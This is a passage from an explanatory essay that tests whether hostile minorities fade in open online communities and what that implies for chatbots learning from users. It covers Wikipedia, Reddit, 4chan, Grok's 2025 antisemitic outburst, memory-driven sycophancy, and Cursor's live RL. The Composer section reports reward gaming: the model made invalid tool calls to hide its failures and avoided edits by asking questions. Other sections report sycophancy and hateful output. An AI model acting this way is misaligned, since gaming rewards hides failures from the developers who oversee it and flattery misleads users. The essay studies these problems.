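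## Whether loud minorities fade in open online communities

Crosbie had no long-running chatbot to cite, so he based his forecast on online forums. Some open communities have lasted for decades, and researchers can read most of what their members wrote. They can use these records to follow what happens to loud minorities over years, which was impossible with Tay because it ran for only sixteen hours.

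The evidence only partly supports Crosbie. Wikipedia's political articles became more balanced on average, and heavily revised ones compare well with a traditional encyclopedia. But small groups write most of the text on the sites researchers have studied, and someone usually has to remove abuse, which rarely fades just because ordinary contributions accumulate.

### A few accounts write most of the text

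According to Pew Research Center's *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019), the most prolific 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of all tweets by American adults, averaging about 36 times as many tweets per person as the other 90%. In the summer of 2021, Pew found that the top 25% produced 97% of the tweets. A bot that learned from Twitter and gave each message equal weight would therefore learn mostly from a loud minority, even if no trolls targeted it.

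Prolific users are not necessarily hostile, but prolific and hostile users overlap on Reddit, a site of thousands of separate forums. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) used data on 18 months of Reddit activity. Only 3.1% of active accounts had posted a severely toxic comment, meaning one that a classifier predicted nine in ten people would find hateful, aggressive or disrespectful. These accounts wrote 33% of everything on the site, toxic or not, which is about 16 times as much per account as the rest.

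Americans surveyed by Lee and colleagues guessed, on average, that about 43% of Reddit accounts had posted such comments. They were much closer when guessing how much of all content these accounts wrote, at about 40%. People seem to notice roughly the right amount of text but greatly overestimate how many people wrote it. Misunderstanding what counted as toxic did not cause the mistake. In one survey, 185 people first sorted sample comments into toxic and not toxic, and did it well, yet all but eight still overestimated the share of accounts.

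This supports Crosbie's claim that hateful voices stand out in such places without being the only ones there. But a bot that counts every message equally would get a third of its material from 3% of the accounts.

The 3.1% figure needs some care, though, because an account joins the toxic group after a single severe comment, and people who write more have more chances to post one. Suppose every comment on Reddit had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being severely toxic, whoever wrote it. Someone with 10 comments would have a 1% chance of joining the group, and someone with 1,000 comments would have a 63% chance. The group would then write far more than its share of comments, even though its members were no ruder than anyone else.

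The size of the minority also depends on the definition. If a comment counts as toxic when the classifier predicts that eight in ten people would object to it, 13.9% of accounts have posted at least one. If the threshold is five in ten, 33.1% have. The adversarial share of BlenderBot 3's conversations also depended on how Meta's researchers defined it.

Other research finds the same imbalance on other platforms. *A longitudinal study of the top 1% toxic Twitter profiles* (2023) describes a Pareto-like distribution of toxic content, in which a few accounts produce most of it. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, reports that a tiny minority also produces most political content, while most users only read. A bot can't learn from these silent readers, who may well be moderate, because they write nothing.

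### Wikipedia's vandals and the people who clean up after them

Almost anyone can change a Wikipedia article, and the change appears at once. Vandals have exploited this since the site's early years. In *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (2007), Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues estimated how often readers of the English edition saw damaged articles between September 2002 and October 2006. They looked for versions that an editor had later undone, where the editor's comment or software suggested a repair, and estimated how many people had viewed each version before it was undone.

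About 5% of the versions were damaged, but only 0.37% of readers' visits to articles landed on a damaged one. The method for detecting damage was rough. When human judges checked a sample, they found that it had missed 38% of the damaged versions and that 23% of the versions it flagged were not damaged. Still, the gap between 5% and 0.37% is large.

A bot that averaged such input would pass on the full 5%. Wikipedia's readers saw damage roughly a fourteenth as often because editors can revert an article to an earlier version. They repaired 42% of the damage before anyone else was likely to have viewed the page.

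The rest could last much longer. About 11% of incidents survived more than 100 views, and 1,260 survived more than 10,000. Someone once deleted all the text of the article "Message", which then stayed blank for 35 hours and about 120,000 views. Priedhorsky and colleagues suggest that there may have been no Wikipedia editors among those tens of thousands of readers.

The chance of landing on a damaged article grew exponentially until the middle of 2006, reaching about 14 times its 2003 level (adjusted for changes in how editors described their repairs). Individual incidents lasted about as long as before, so the increase came from more vandalism. Growth seems to have stopped only when editors began widely using programs that repair vandalism automatically. Some early vandals probably got bored, as Crosbie would expect, but others more than replaced them as the site became popular.

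*HelloFresh* (2024) reports that Wikipedia editors made about 7 million edits in January 2024 and reverted about 300,000 of them, or 4%. The rate is 5.3% in *WPTokens* (2026), a dataset covering the French edition from 2001 to April 2026. Both figures include disputes between sincere editors, so we can't compare them directly with the earlier estimate of vandalism. But there is no sign that two decades of ordinary contributions have made reverting unnecessary.

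Wikipedia also has a loud minority, which does much of the useful work. Priedhorsky and colleagues measured each editor's contribution by counting how many times readers viewed the words that editor had added. By this measure, the most active 0.1% of editors, about 4,200 people, had contributed 44% of what readers saw, and their share was growing. Wikipedia, like a message-weighted bot, is therefore not a representative sample of its contributors. It benefits from its most active contributors because they mostly want it to be good.

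### Active users on Reddit and on Wikipedia

Weighting every message equally can make a bot ruder or politer than weighting every person equally, depending on how the most active users write. Blumer and Kleinberg (2024), in *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, analysed nearly 500 million comments from Reddit and from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss the articles. The people who wrote the most had the highest average toxicity on Reddit but the lowest on Wikipedia. A message-weighted bot would therefore learn a ruder style than a person-weighted one from Reddit, but a politer style from Wikipedia.

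People who went on to write a lot already differed from occasional users in their first post, so frequent posting probably didn't make them ruder or politer. Blumer and Kleinberg note that Wikipedia strongly enforces its social norms. Rude newcomers may therefore leave early or be banned there, while on Reddit they can stay and keep writing.

Some people changed as well. Before about 2013, users of both sites tended to become less toxic the longer they stayed. Since then they have tended to become more toxic, although on Wikipedia this is clear only for people who wrote few comments. On Reddit, the trend in the share of a person's comments that other users voted down reversed in the same way around 2015.

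Blumer and Kleinberg do not establish why the trend changed, but the change weakens an argument based on the history of forums. Crosbie took his examples from the early 2000s, and by the time Microsoft released Tay in 2016, people on these two large sites were no longer mellowing with experience.

### Did Wikipedia's political slant fade?

Political bias is a closer comparison than vandalism for Crosbie's prediction that Tay would become more "centrist". Vandalism is easy to recognise and delete, but people disagree about what counts as bias, and they can't settle that disagreement by restoring an old version.

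Greenstein and Zhu (2012) measured the slant of about 28,000 Wikipedia articles on American politics in *Collective Intelligence and Neutral Point of View*. They used a list of 1,000 phrases that one party's members of Congress had used more than the other's, such as "civil rights" for Democrats and "illegal immigration" for Republicans. An article's score is negative if its phrases lean Democratic and positive if they lean Republican. The score is rough for individual articles, since about 40% contained only one phrase from the list.

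The average slant shrank from −0.53 in 2002 to −0.18 in 2003 and −0.07 by 2010. At first sight, this matches Crosbie's prediction for Tay.

However, the average slant changed mainly because people added new articles that leaned the other way, not because they corrected the early ones. If a site has 100 articles with a slant of −0.5 and people add 100 with a slant of +0.5, the average becomes zero, although every article is still slanted. Of the 12,902 articles whose slant Greenstein and Zhu could measure in both an early version and the latest one, only 9% had switched sides. Articles that began in 2002 and 2003 remained more slanted than newer ones.

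A chatbot could become "centrist" in the same sense. Its replies might be balanced on average while its answer on each subject stayed as biased as the first users had made it. Someone who asked about abortion would still get a biased answer, even if the bot's answers about trade leaned the other way.

Part of the reason is that attention on Wikipedia is very uneven. Half of all revisions went to 3.3% of the political articles, and most of the others received too few for many people to have checked them. Other things being equal, articles with considerably more contributors (one standard deviation more) were 18% less biased, while a similar increase in revisions went with 12% more bias. Greenstein and Zhu think the added bias may reflect edit wars, in which opponents repeatedly undo each other's changes. If the same is true of a chatbot, learning from many people should reduce its bias more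 than learning a great deal from a few.

Later findings were more favourable to Crosbie. In *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, Greenstein and Zhu (2018) compared 3,918 Wikipedia articles with expert-written Encyclopædia Britannica articles on the same subjects. Wikipedia's articles were more biased overall and leaned more towards the Democrats, but the gap shrank with revision and was negligible for heavily revised articles.

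In *Ideological Segregation among Online Collaborators*, Greenstein, Gu and Zhu (2016) found that Wikipedia's editors also tended to edit articles whose slant was the opposite of their own. Experienced editors' contributions became less extreme over time, and the editors who had been the most extreme changed the most. Chance may explain part of that last result, since unusually extreme early contributions are often followed by ones closer to the average. Even so, the findings suggest that a biased article can attract the people most likely to correct it. The same could happen with a biased chatbot if people enjoyed arguing with it, but this isn't certain.

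Wikipedia also has a neutrality rule, which requires editors to present all significant views fairly and without taking a side. Jimmy Wales, its co-founder, said that a view held by an extremely small minority does not belong in the encyclopedia, whether or not it is true. Editors are therefore trying to meet a standard that excludes the extremes. An article they have argued over for years may well be moderate, but it isn't a sample of their opinions. A bot that merely learned to talk like those editors would reproduce their quarrels too.

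### How a horror forum kept its customs

Newcomers can dilute good behaviour as well as bad. Users of Usenet, an early system of discussion groups, complained every September about new university students who didn't know the customs. In 1994 America Online connected its customers to Usenet, and newcomers then kept arriving all year. Internet users still call this kind of influx an "Eternal September".

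Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016), in *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, studied NoSleep, a forum that survived a large influx of newcomers. It is a part of Reddit where people publish horror stories and everyone treats them as true. Readers aren't allowed to ask whether a story really happened, or even to compliment the author on it. In May 2014, when NoSleep had about 240,000 subscribers, Reddit began subscribing every new user to it automatically. The number of subscribers doubled in less than a month and later reached the millions.

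NoSleep kept its strange rule, which it should have lost within weeks if a community's customs were simply the average of what its members would do anyway. Many of the automatic subscribers probably never posted, so fewer new people took part than subscribed. But the people Kiene and colleagues interviewed remembered a lot of rule-breaking, and said the forum came through it largely intact.

They credited moderators, ordinary members and software. A dozen moderators, who coordinated in a private forum, removed comments and banned people. Ordinary members voted down comments that broke the rule until Reddit hid them. Software helped both groups by flagging likely violations, reminding people of the rules in the comment box and limiting everyone to one new story a day.

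The moderators annoyed some established members by tightening the rules to deal with newcomers and barring stories about demons and vampires. One writer said that he contributed less as a result. The evidence is also thin, because Kiene and colleagues interviewed only 12 people and measured no comments. Just one of the 12 had left the forum, so they may have missed the people whom the influx hurt most.

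Still, NoSleep is a counterexample to the idea that an open community comes to resemble its newest members. A small group that arrived early and enforced its customs seems to have outlasted a much larger group that didn't share them. The same could happen in a hostile forum. Crosbie himself wrote that the cultures of the early forums often "tacitly rewarded hateful speech". If regulars applaud slurs and mock anyone who objects, ordinary newcomers may adapt or leave, and the hostility can survive even though most people who try the forum dislike it.

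### 4chan's boards did not converge

Crosbie thought his main example, 4chan's /lgbt/ board, succeeded because anonymity and the short life of posts made such places accept, in some ways, any departure from society's norms.

That may explain how /lgbt/ could exist, but it does not show that the site's users moved towards a common middle. If they had, /pol/ would have become milder, or /lgbt/ more hostile. Instead, people who wanted different things went to different boards. /pol/ opened in 2011, more than four years before its users targeted Tay, so it had time to become milder.

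Suppose that two boards are equally busy, and that 60% of the posts on one are hostile and 4% on the other. The average for the site is 32%, which describes neither board. A bot that learned from both might be hostile in 32% of its replies on either board, which is eight times the rate among users of the friendly one. Or it might learn to tell the two groups of users apart and match the style of each, as some models did in the experiments on cues and bad behaviour. That would be closer to how 4chan works, but the trolls would still get the replies they wanted and could keep posting screenshots of them.

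4chan is also a poor guide to how a learning bot would behave, because its posts are short-lived. The site deletes old threads to make room for new ones, so a board stays hostile mainly because hostile people keep coming back. If everyone on /pol/ lost interest, their posts would soon disappear, but a bot that had learned from them could still repeat the same things to people who had never visited the board.

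Voat, an imitation of Reddit with looser rules, is a less encouraging example than /lgbt/. It attracted many users in 2015, when Reddit banned several hateful forums and their members needed somewhere to go. Anyone could join Voat, but people who wanted an ordinary forum had little reason to leave Reddit. The site still had a reputation for racism and conspiracy theories when it closed in December 2020. An abusive chatbot may also struggle to attract ordinary users, since anyone who finds it unpleasant can use another one.

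### Giving a chatbot the tools of a community

Communities that kept abuse in check relied on tools that Tay's users did not have. Ordinary users could not undo what a troll had taught the bot. They could tell Tay that a remark was disgusting, but a bot that learns by imitation would treat the complaint as an example of how to reply to such remarks. It might then give trolls a better answer, but it would still have learned the original remark.

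A bot also gives one reply at a time, while a forum shows many comments together. If 5% of the comments in a forum are hostile, someone who reads 20 of them will typically see one insult and 19 other comments, perhaps including some that object to it. At the same rate, a bot gives one person in 20 an insult as the answer to a question, with no other replies to put it in proportion.

Developers could give a bot rough equivalents of most of these tools:

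| In a community | For a learning chatbot |
|---|---|
| Members revert a bad edit | Developers delete a stored phrase or restore an earlier copy of the model |
| Members vote a comment down until the site hides it | Users rate replies, and the bot learns from the ratings |
| Moderators ban repeat offenders | Developers stop training on those accounts' messages |
| The site limits how often one person can post | Developers limit how many messages from one person they use |
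| Groups have separate boards | Developers run separate bots for different groups |
| Members see what others have written | Developers publish what the bot has recently learned |

The limit on posting is probably the easiest to copy. In the earlier example of 50 trolls among 1,000 users, the trolls write 72% of what the bot learns from. If the developer uses at most five messages per person, the trolls' share falls to 12%, and with a limit of two it falls to 5%, which is also their share of users. Nobody has to decide who is a troll, but the limit works only if trolls can't easily open new accounts, and it doesn't help if most of the people who talk to the bot are hostile.

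Reverting is much harder to copy in a chatbot. Wikipedia keeps a separate history for every article, so an editor can undo one change to one page. A developer can do roughly the same with a bot that stores phrases, by deleting one, but there is no simple way to remove one person's contribution from a neural network. The developer can go back to an earlier copy, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but the bot then loses everything other users have taught it since, unless the developer has kept the messages and retrains it without the trolls'.

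Wikipedia also has many volunteers who look for damage. Priedhorsky and colleagues calculated that checking each edit once would take about 28,000 people, each spending five minutes a day, at a time when Wikipedia received 280,000 edits daily. A popular chatbot may receive far more messages than that. Most of those messages are private, so other users can't check them, and few people would volunteer to check messages for a company's product.

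A developer could let users flag statements the bot should forget. Trolls would use this feature too, just as vandals on Wikipedia delete good text. Wikipedia copes because every deletion is public and anybody can reverse it. A bot would need the same protection, including a public list of what users had asked it to forget.

With such tools, a chatbot would be most comparable to the heavily revised Wikipedia articles, which are also the strongest evidence for Crosbie's argument. Many people with different views worked on the same subject, and they could all see and change the result. A bot might improve in the same way on subjects that many people care about, but on less popular ones, what its first few teachers taught it could go unchanged for years.

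## Learning shared by all users and adaptation to one user

Crosbie pictured a single bot that learned from everyone who talked to it. Developers of the major assistants of 2026 instead train them in batches, on conversations they have selected, and much of what an assistant learns from one person affects only its replies to that person.

Users can influence a chatbot in three ways. Their conversations may become training data for the next version of the model, which changes it for everyone. A memory feature may keep notes about them to use in their later chats. Whatever they type also becomes context for the next reply. Only training on their conversations could make the chatbot resemble its users as a group, so the dilution argument could apply only to that.

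### What companies do with people's chats

Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* reports that researchers studied the privacy policies of six American companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and found that all six train models on users' chats by default. A comparison of four assistants shows that the details vary. The comparison draws on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and answers that xAI (2025) published for users of its chatbot Grok.

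| Assistant | When the company may train on chats | Chats it leaves out | If a user rates a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unless the user opts out | Temporary chats and, by default, business accounts | It may use the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
| Claude | If the user allows it | Chats the user has deleted | It may use the feedback |
| Gemini | While the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Temporary chats | It may use the rating and the last 24 hours of chats, even with the setting off |
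| Grok | Unless the user opts out | Private chats and business accounts | It may use the feedback, even after an opt-out |

Anthropic presents training on Claude chats as the user's choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, points out that the company changed the default in September 2025 and may now use chats unless users opt out. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* also introduced a five-year retention period for users who allow training. A conversation could therefore enter the training data again years later, when its author may have stopped using the bot.

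The rules on ratings give people who rate replies some extra influence. Suppose 40% of ChatGPT's users opt out, and users in both groups rate a reply in one conversation out of 20. Of every 1,000 conversations, OpenAI could use all 600 from users who did not opt out and the 20 rated ones from users who did. Rated conversations would then make up 8% of the usable material, compared with 5% of all conversations.

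Companies also don't have to train a model to repeat what they collect. Google's human reviewers mark replies that are poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that help it detect misuse. It could therefore use a troll's message to train a filter to recognise abuse without training Claude to write abuse.

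None of these companies describes an assistant that changes continuously as people type. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it had released five major updates to that model in ChatGPT in about a year. For each update, it tested many small changes separately, combined them, ran automatic and expert checks, and tried the result on a small number of users. These checks missed the flattery, but they would probably catch anything as crude as Tay's slurs. Trolls who arrived on launch day could affect only a later release, and OpenAI would have several chances to discard their messages first.

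How long such messages matter depends on where each round of training begins. OpenAI describes taking a pretrained model, fine-tuning it on good answers written by people or existing models, and then training it with rewards. If a developer returns to the pretrained model for every version, abuse from an old batch of chats affects the new version only if the developer reuses that batch or the old model wrote some of the new examples. Otherwise, the abuse has no effect, even without ordinary messages to dilute it. If the developer continues from the previous version, the effect of old abuse can persist or fade, as in the experiments on forgetting. OpenAI doesn't say which it does, and the companies disclose little about how much of their training data comes from chats.

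### Why memory gives each user a different bot

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, describe how memory usually works in assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Software extracts short statements from a person's conversations, for example that the person is vegetarian, and inserts them into the text that the model reads at the start of each new conversation. If a user *u* asks a question *q*, the reply is a random draw from

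f_θ(reply | *M*ᵤ, *q*),

where *M*ᵤ is the list of statements about that user and θ stands for the model's parameters. Everyone shares θ, but each person has a separate *M*ᵤ. A troll who fills their own list with abuse changes nothing for anyone else, and ordinary users can't dilute the troll's list.

Averages can hide how a bot treats individual users. Suppose a bot has 1,000 users, and its memories lead it to give abusive replies 40% of the time to 50 of them and never to the rest. If everyone uses it equally, 2% of its replies are abusive. If 9,000 ordinary users then join, the figure falls to 0.2%, which looks like successful dilution. But the original 50 still get abusive replies 40% of the time, and everyone else still gets none.

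Even one person's later messages may not dilute their earlier ones. Like a stored phrase, a statement in memory stays there until the user or the software removes it. If the software once noted that someone believes a conspiracy theory, the model may read that note before every new conversation, even after a hundred chats about cooking.

### How much memory increases agreement

Adaptation to one user matters because memory can make a model more sycophantic, besides helping it recall facts such as the user's diet or job title. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks, during which they sent an average of 90 messages each.

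The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers decide who was at fault. In all ten, the readers had blamed the person asking. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that this person had done anything wrong. Each model answered without any background, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile distilled from that history.

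| Model | Sycophantic replies without background | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

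For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the complete history it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect that the facts in the profile mattered less than the accompanying instruction to personalise the reply. Some of the effect had nothing to do with the students. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9 points, when given unrelated conversations of similar length generated by another model.

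Another language model judged the replies, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. The result for GPT 5.1 shows that memory does not necessarily make a model more agreeable. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy.

Political answers are a closer test of whether a bot becomes "centrist". Two of the models explained policies on ten subjects, such as abortion and taxes, and the students rated how well each explanation matched their own views. Having a student's conversation history brought the explanations closer to that student's views only when the model could work out the student's politics from it. In those cases, the match improved by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. GPT 4.1 Mini worked out the politics of 71% of students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for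 45%. A bot that adapts this way moves towards each user's position, so a wider range of users gives it a wider range of answers.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 cases in which a remembered belief might distort an answer that should have been neutral. The median model failed nearly 98% of them. That figure needs careful interpretation because the researchers had used an automatic search to find cases that made models fail, and they counted a case as failed if any of three replies was bad. If the three replies were independent, a 98% failure rate would mean roughly 70% of single replies were bad. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed 59% of cases, or about 26% of single replies on the same assumption.

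Switching memory off substantially reduced the failures. The researchers also tried showing the model only memories that closely resembled the question. On average, the strictest filter cut sycophantic failures from 88% to 14%, but the models then failed to make full use of helpful memories in 97% of the cases that called for them, up from 20%. This was close to having no memory at all, which suggests that developers can't easily remove the sycophancy without losing the useful part of personalisation.

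Logs of real conversations show a similar match between bots and individual users. For each conversation in ShareChat, Yan and colleagues compared the average toxicity of the user's messages with that of the bot's replies. On all five services, the two tended to rise together (rank correlations of 0.45 to 0.66, depending on the service and the classifier). This doesn't prove that users made the bots toxic. Some users had asked for explicit or abusive text and got it, others may have been reacting to a bad reply, and some topics trigger the classifiers no matter who is writing. But it does mean that the low average toxicity of these services doesn't describe their worst or best conversations.

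### What went wrong with Grok in July 2025

Grok replies in public on the social network X, as Tay did when the site was called Twitter. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, involves no learning from users, although the episode looked like a repeat of Tay.

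According to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally brought back some old instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI identified these lines by experimenting with the instructions, and said that together they made Grok follow the earlier posts in a thread, including any hate speech, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

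The update was live for 16 hours, about as long as Tay was online. xAI then took Grok offline, deleted the old code and published the new instructions. Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts* quotes the company as saying the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

If that is right, the dilution argument doesn't apply to this case. Millions of friendly posts elsewhere on X would not have improved Grok's replies in a thread full of extremists, because Grok was responding to that thread. Waiting would not have helped either, because each new hostile thread would have had the same effect while the instructions remained. But xAI could stop the abuse by deleting a few lines of the instructions, without retraining Grok.

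Abuse that a model learned in training is harder to remove. When GPT-4o began flattering users, new instructions fixed much of the problem within hours, but OpenAI still had to restore an earlier version of the model. If Tay was only echoing what people had just typed, its case was closer to Grok's than to GPT-4o's.

There are reasons to doubt that the instructions were the only cause. That account comes from the company responsible, and Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. The fact-checking site PolitiFact attributed Grok's repeated scandals to its training material as well as its instructions. Musk had also announced an improved Grok only four days earlier. Instructions to be blunt and engaging don't supply the content of an antisemitic joke, so the model must have picked that up from its training text or from the posts it was given.

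A mistake in the instructions could still influence later models. Grok can search public posts on X, so it might read its own abusive replies, or posts quoting them, when it answers someone else. Such posts can also end up in training data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists public posts and forums among its training data sources and mentions filters that remove hate speech. A news report about "MechaHitler" would probably pass such a filter, and *Alignment Pretraining* found that training text about AI systems can affect how a model behaves. Nobody seems to have measured whether the Grok episode had any such effect.

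### A coding model that learns every few hours

Some developers train on live use much more often than OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Daily Dose of DS's *RL course part 13* reports that in March 2026 the programming software company Cursor described a system that can release a new version of its coding model, Composer, every five hours.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain how each cycle works:

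1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version.
2. Software turns users' responses into rewards.
3. Cursor adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. The new version takes a set of automatic tests.
5. If it has not become significantly worse, Cursor releases it and starts again.

Because the cycle is so short, nearly all the data in each update comes from the version that users currently have. Jackson and colleagues prefer this because training on the behaviour of older versions makes it easier to reinforce a habit past the point where it helps. In a comparison with real users, this training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in people's code and users 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied reply. The gains are modest, and Cursor reports them without margins of error.

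Composer learns from how people respond to its work, not by imitating what they type, so swearing at it would not teach it to swear. To corrupt it, enough trolls to matter among billions of tokens would have to do something like keep bad code and complain about good code, and the result would still have to pass the tests. Composer doesn't learn its basic character from these users. Cursor built a later version, *Composer 2.5*, on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and such a model has already learned from a vast amount of other text.

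The problems that Jackson and colleagues report came from ordinary use. Composer calls tools, for instance to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any example in which a call was invalid. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the discarded failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as bad examples.

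In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The share of replies containing edits began to fall, and would have kept falling steeply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward.

More users would not have corrected either habit. In both cases, Composer's behaviour kept its failures out of the data it later learned from, so more use would have reinforced the fault. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training at least exposes such tricks, because people trying to get work done notice when a model stops being useful. That is plausible for code, where an evasive answer leaves the job undone, but less plausible for conversation, where people may enjoy the habit a developer wants to remove.

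Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations and types of work. Each would learn from a smaller, more uniform group, so it would be less likely to resemble programmers in general.
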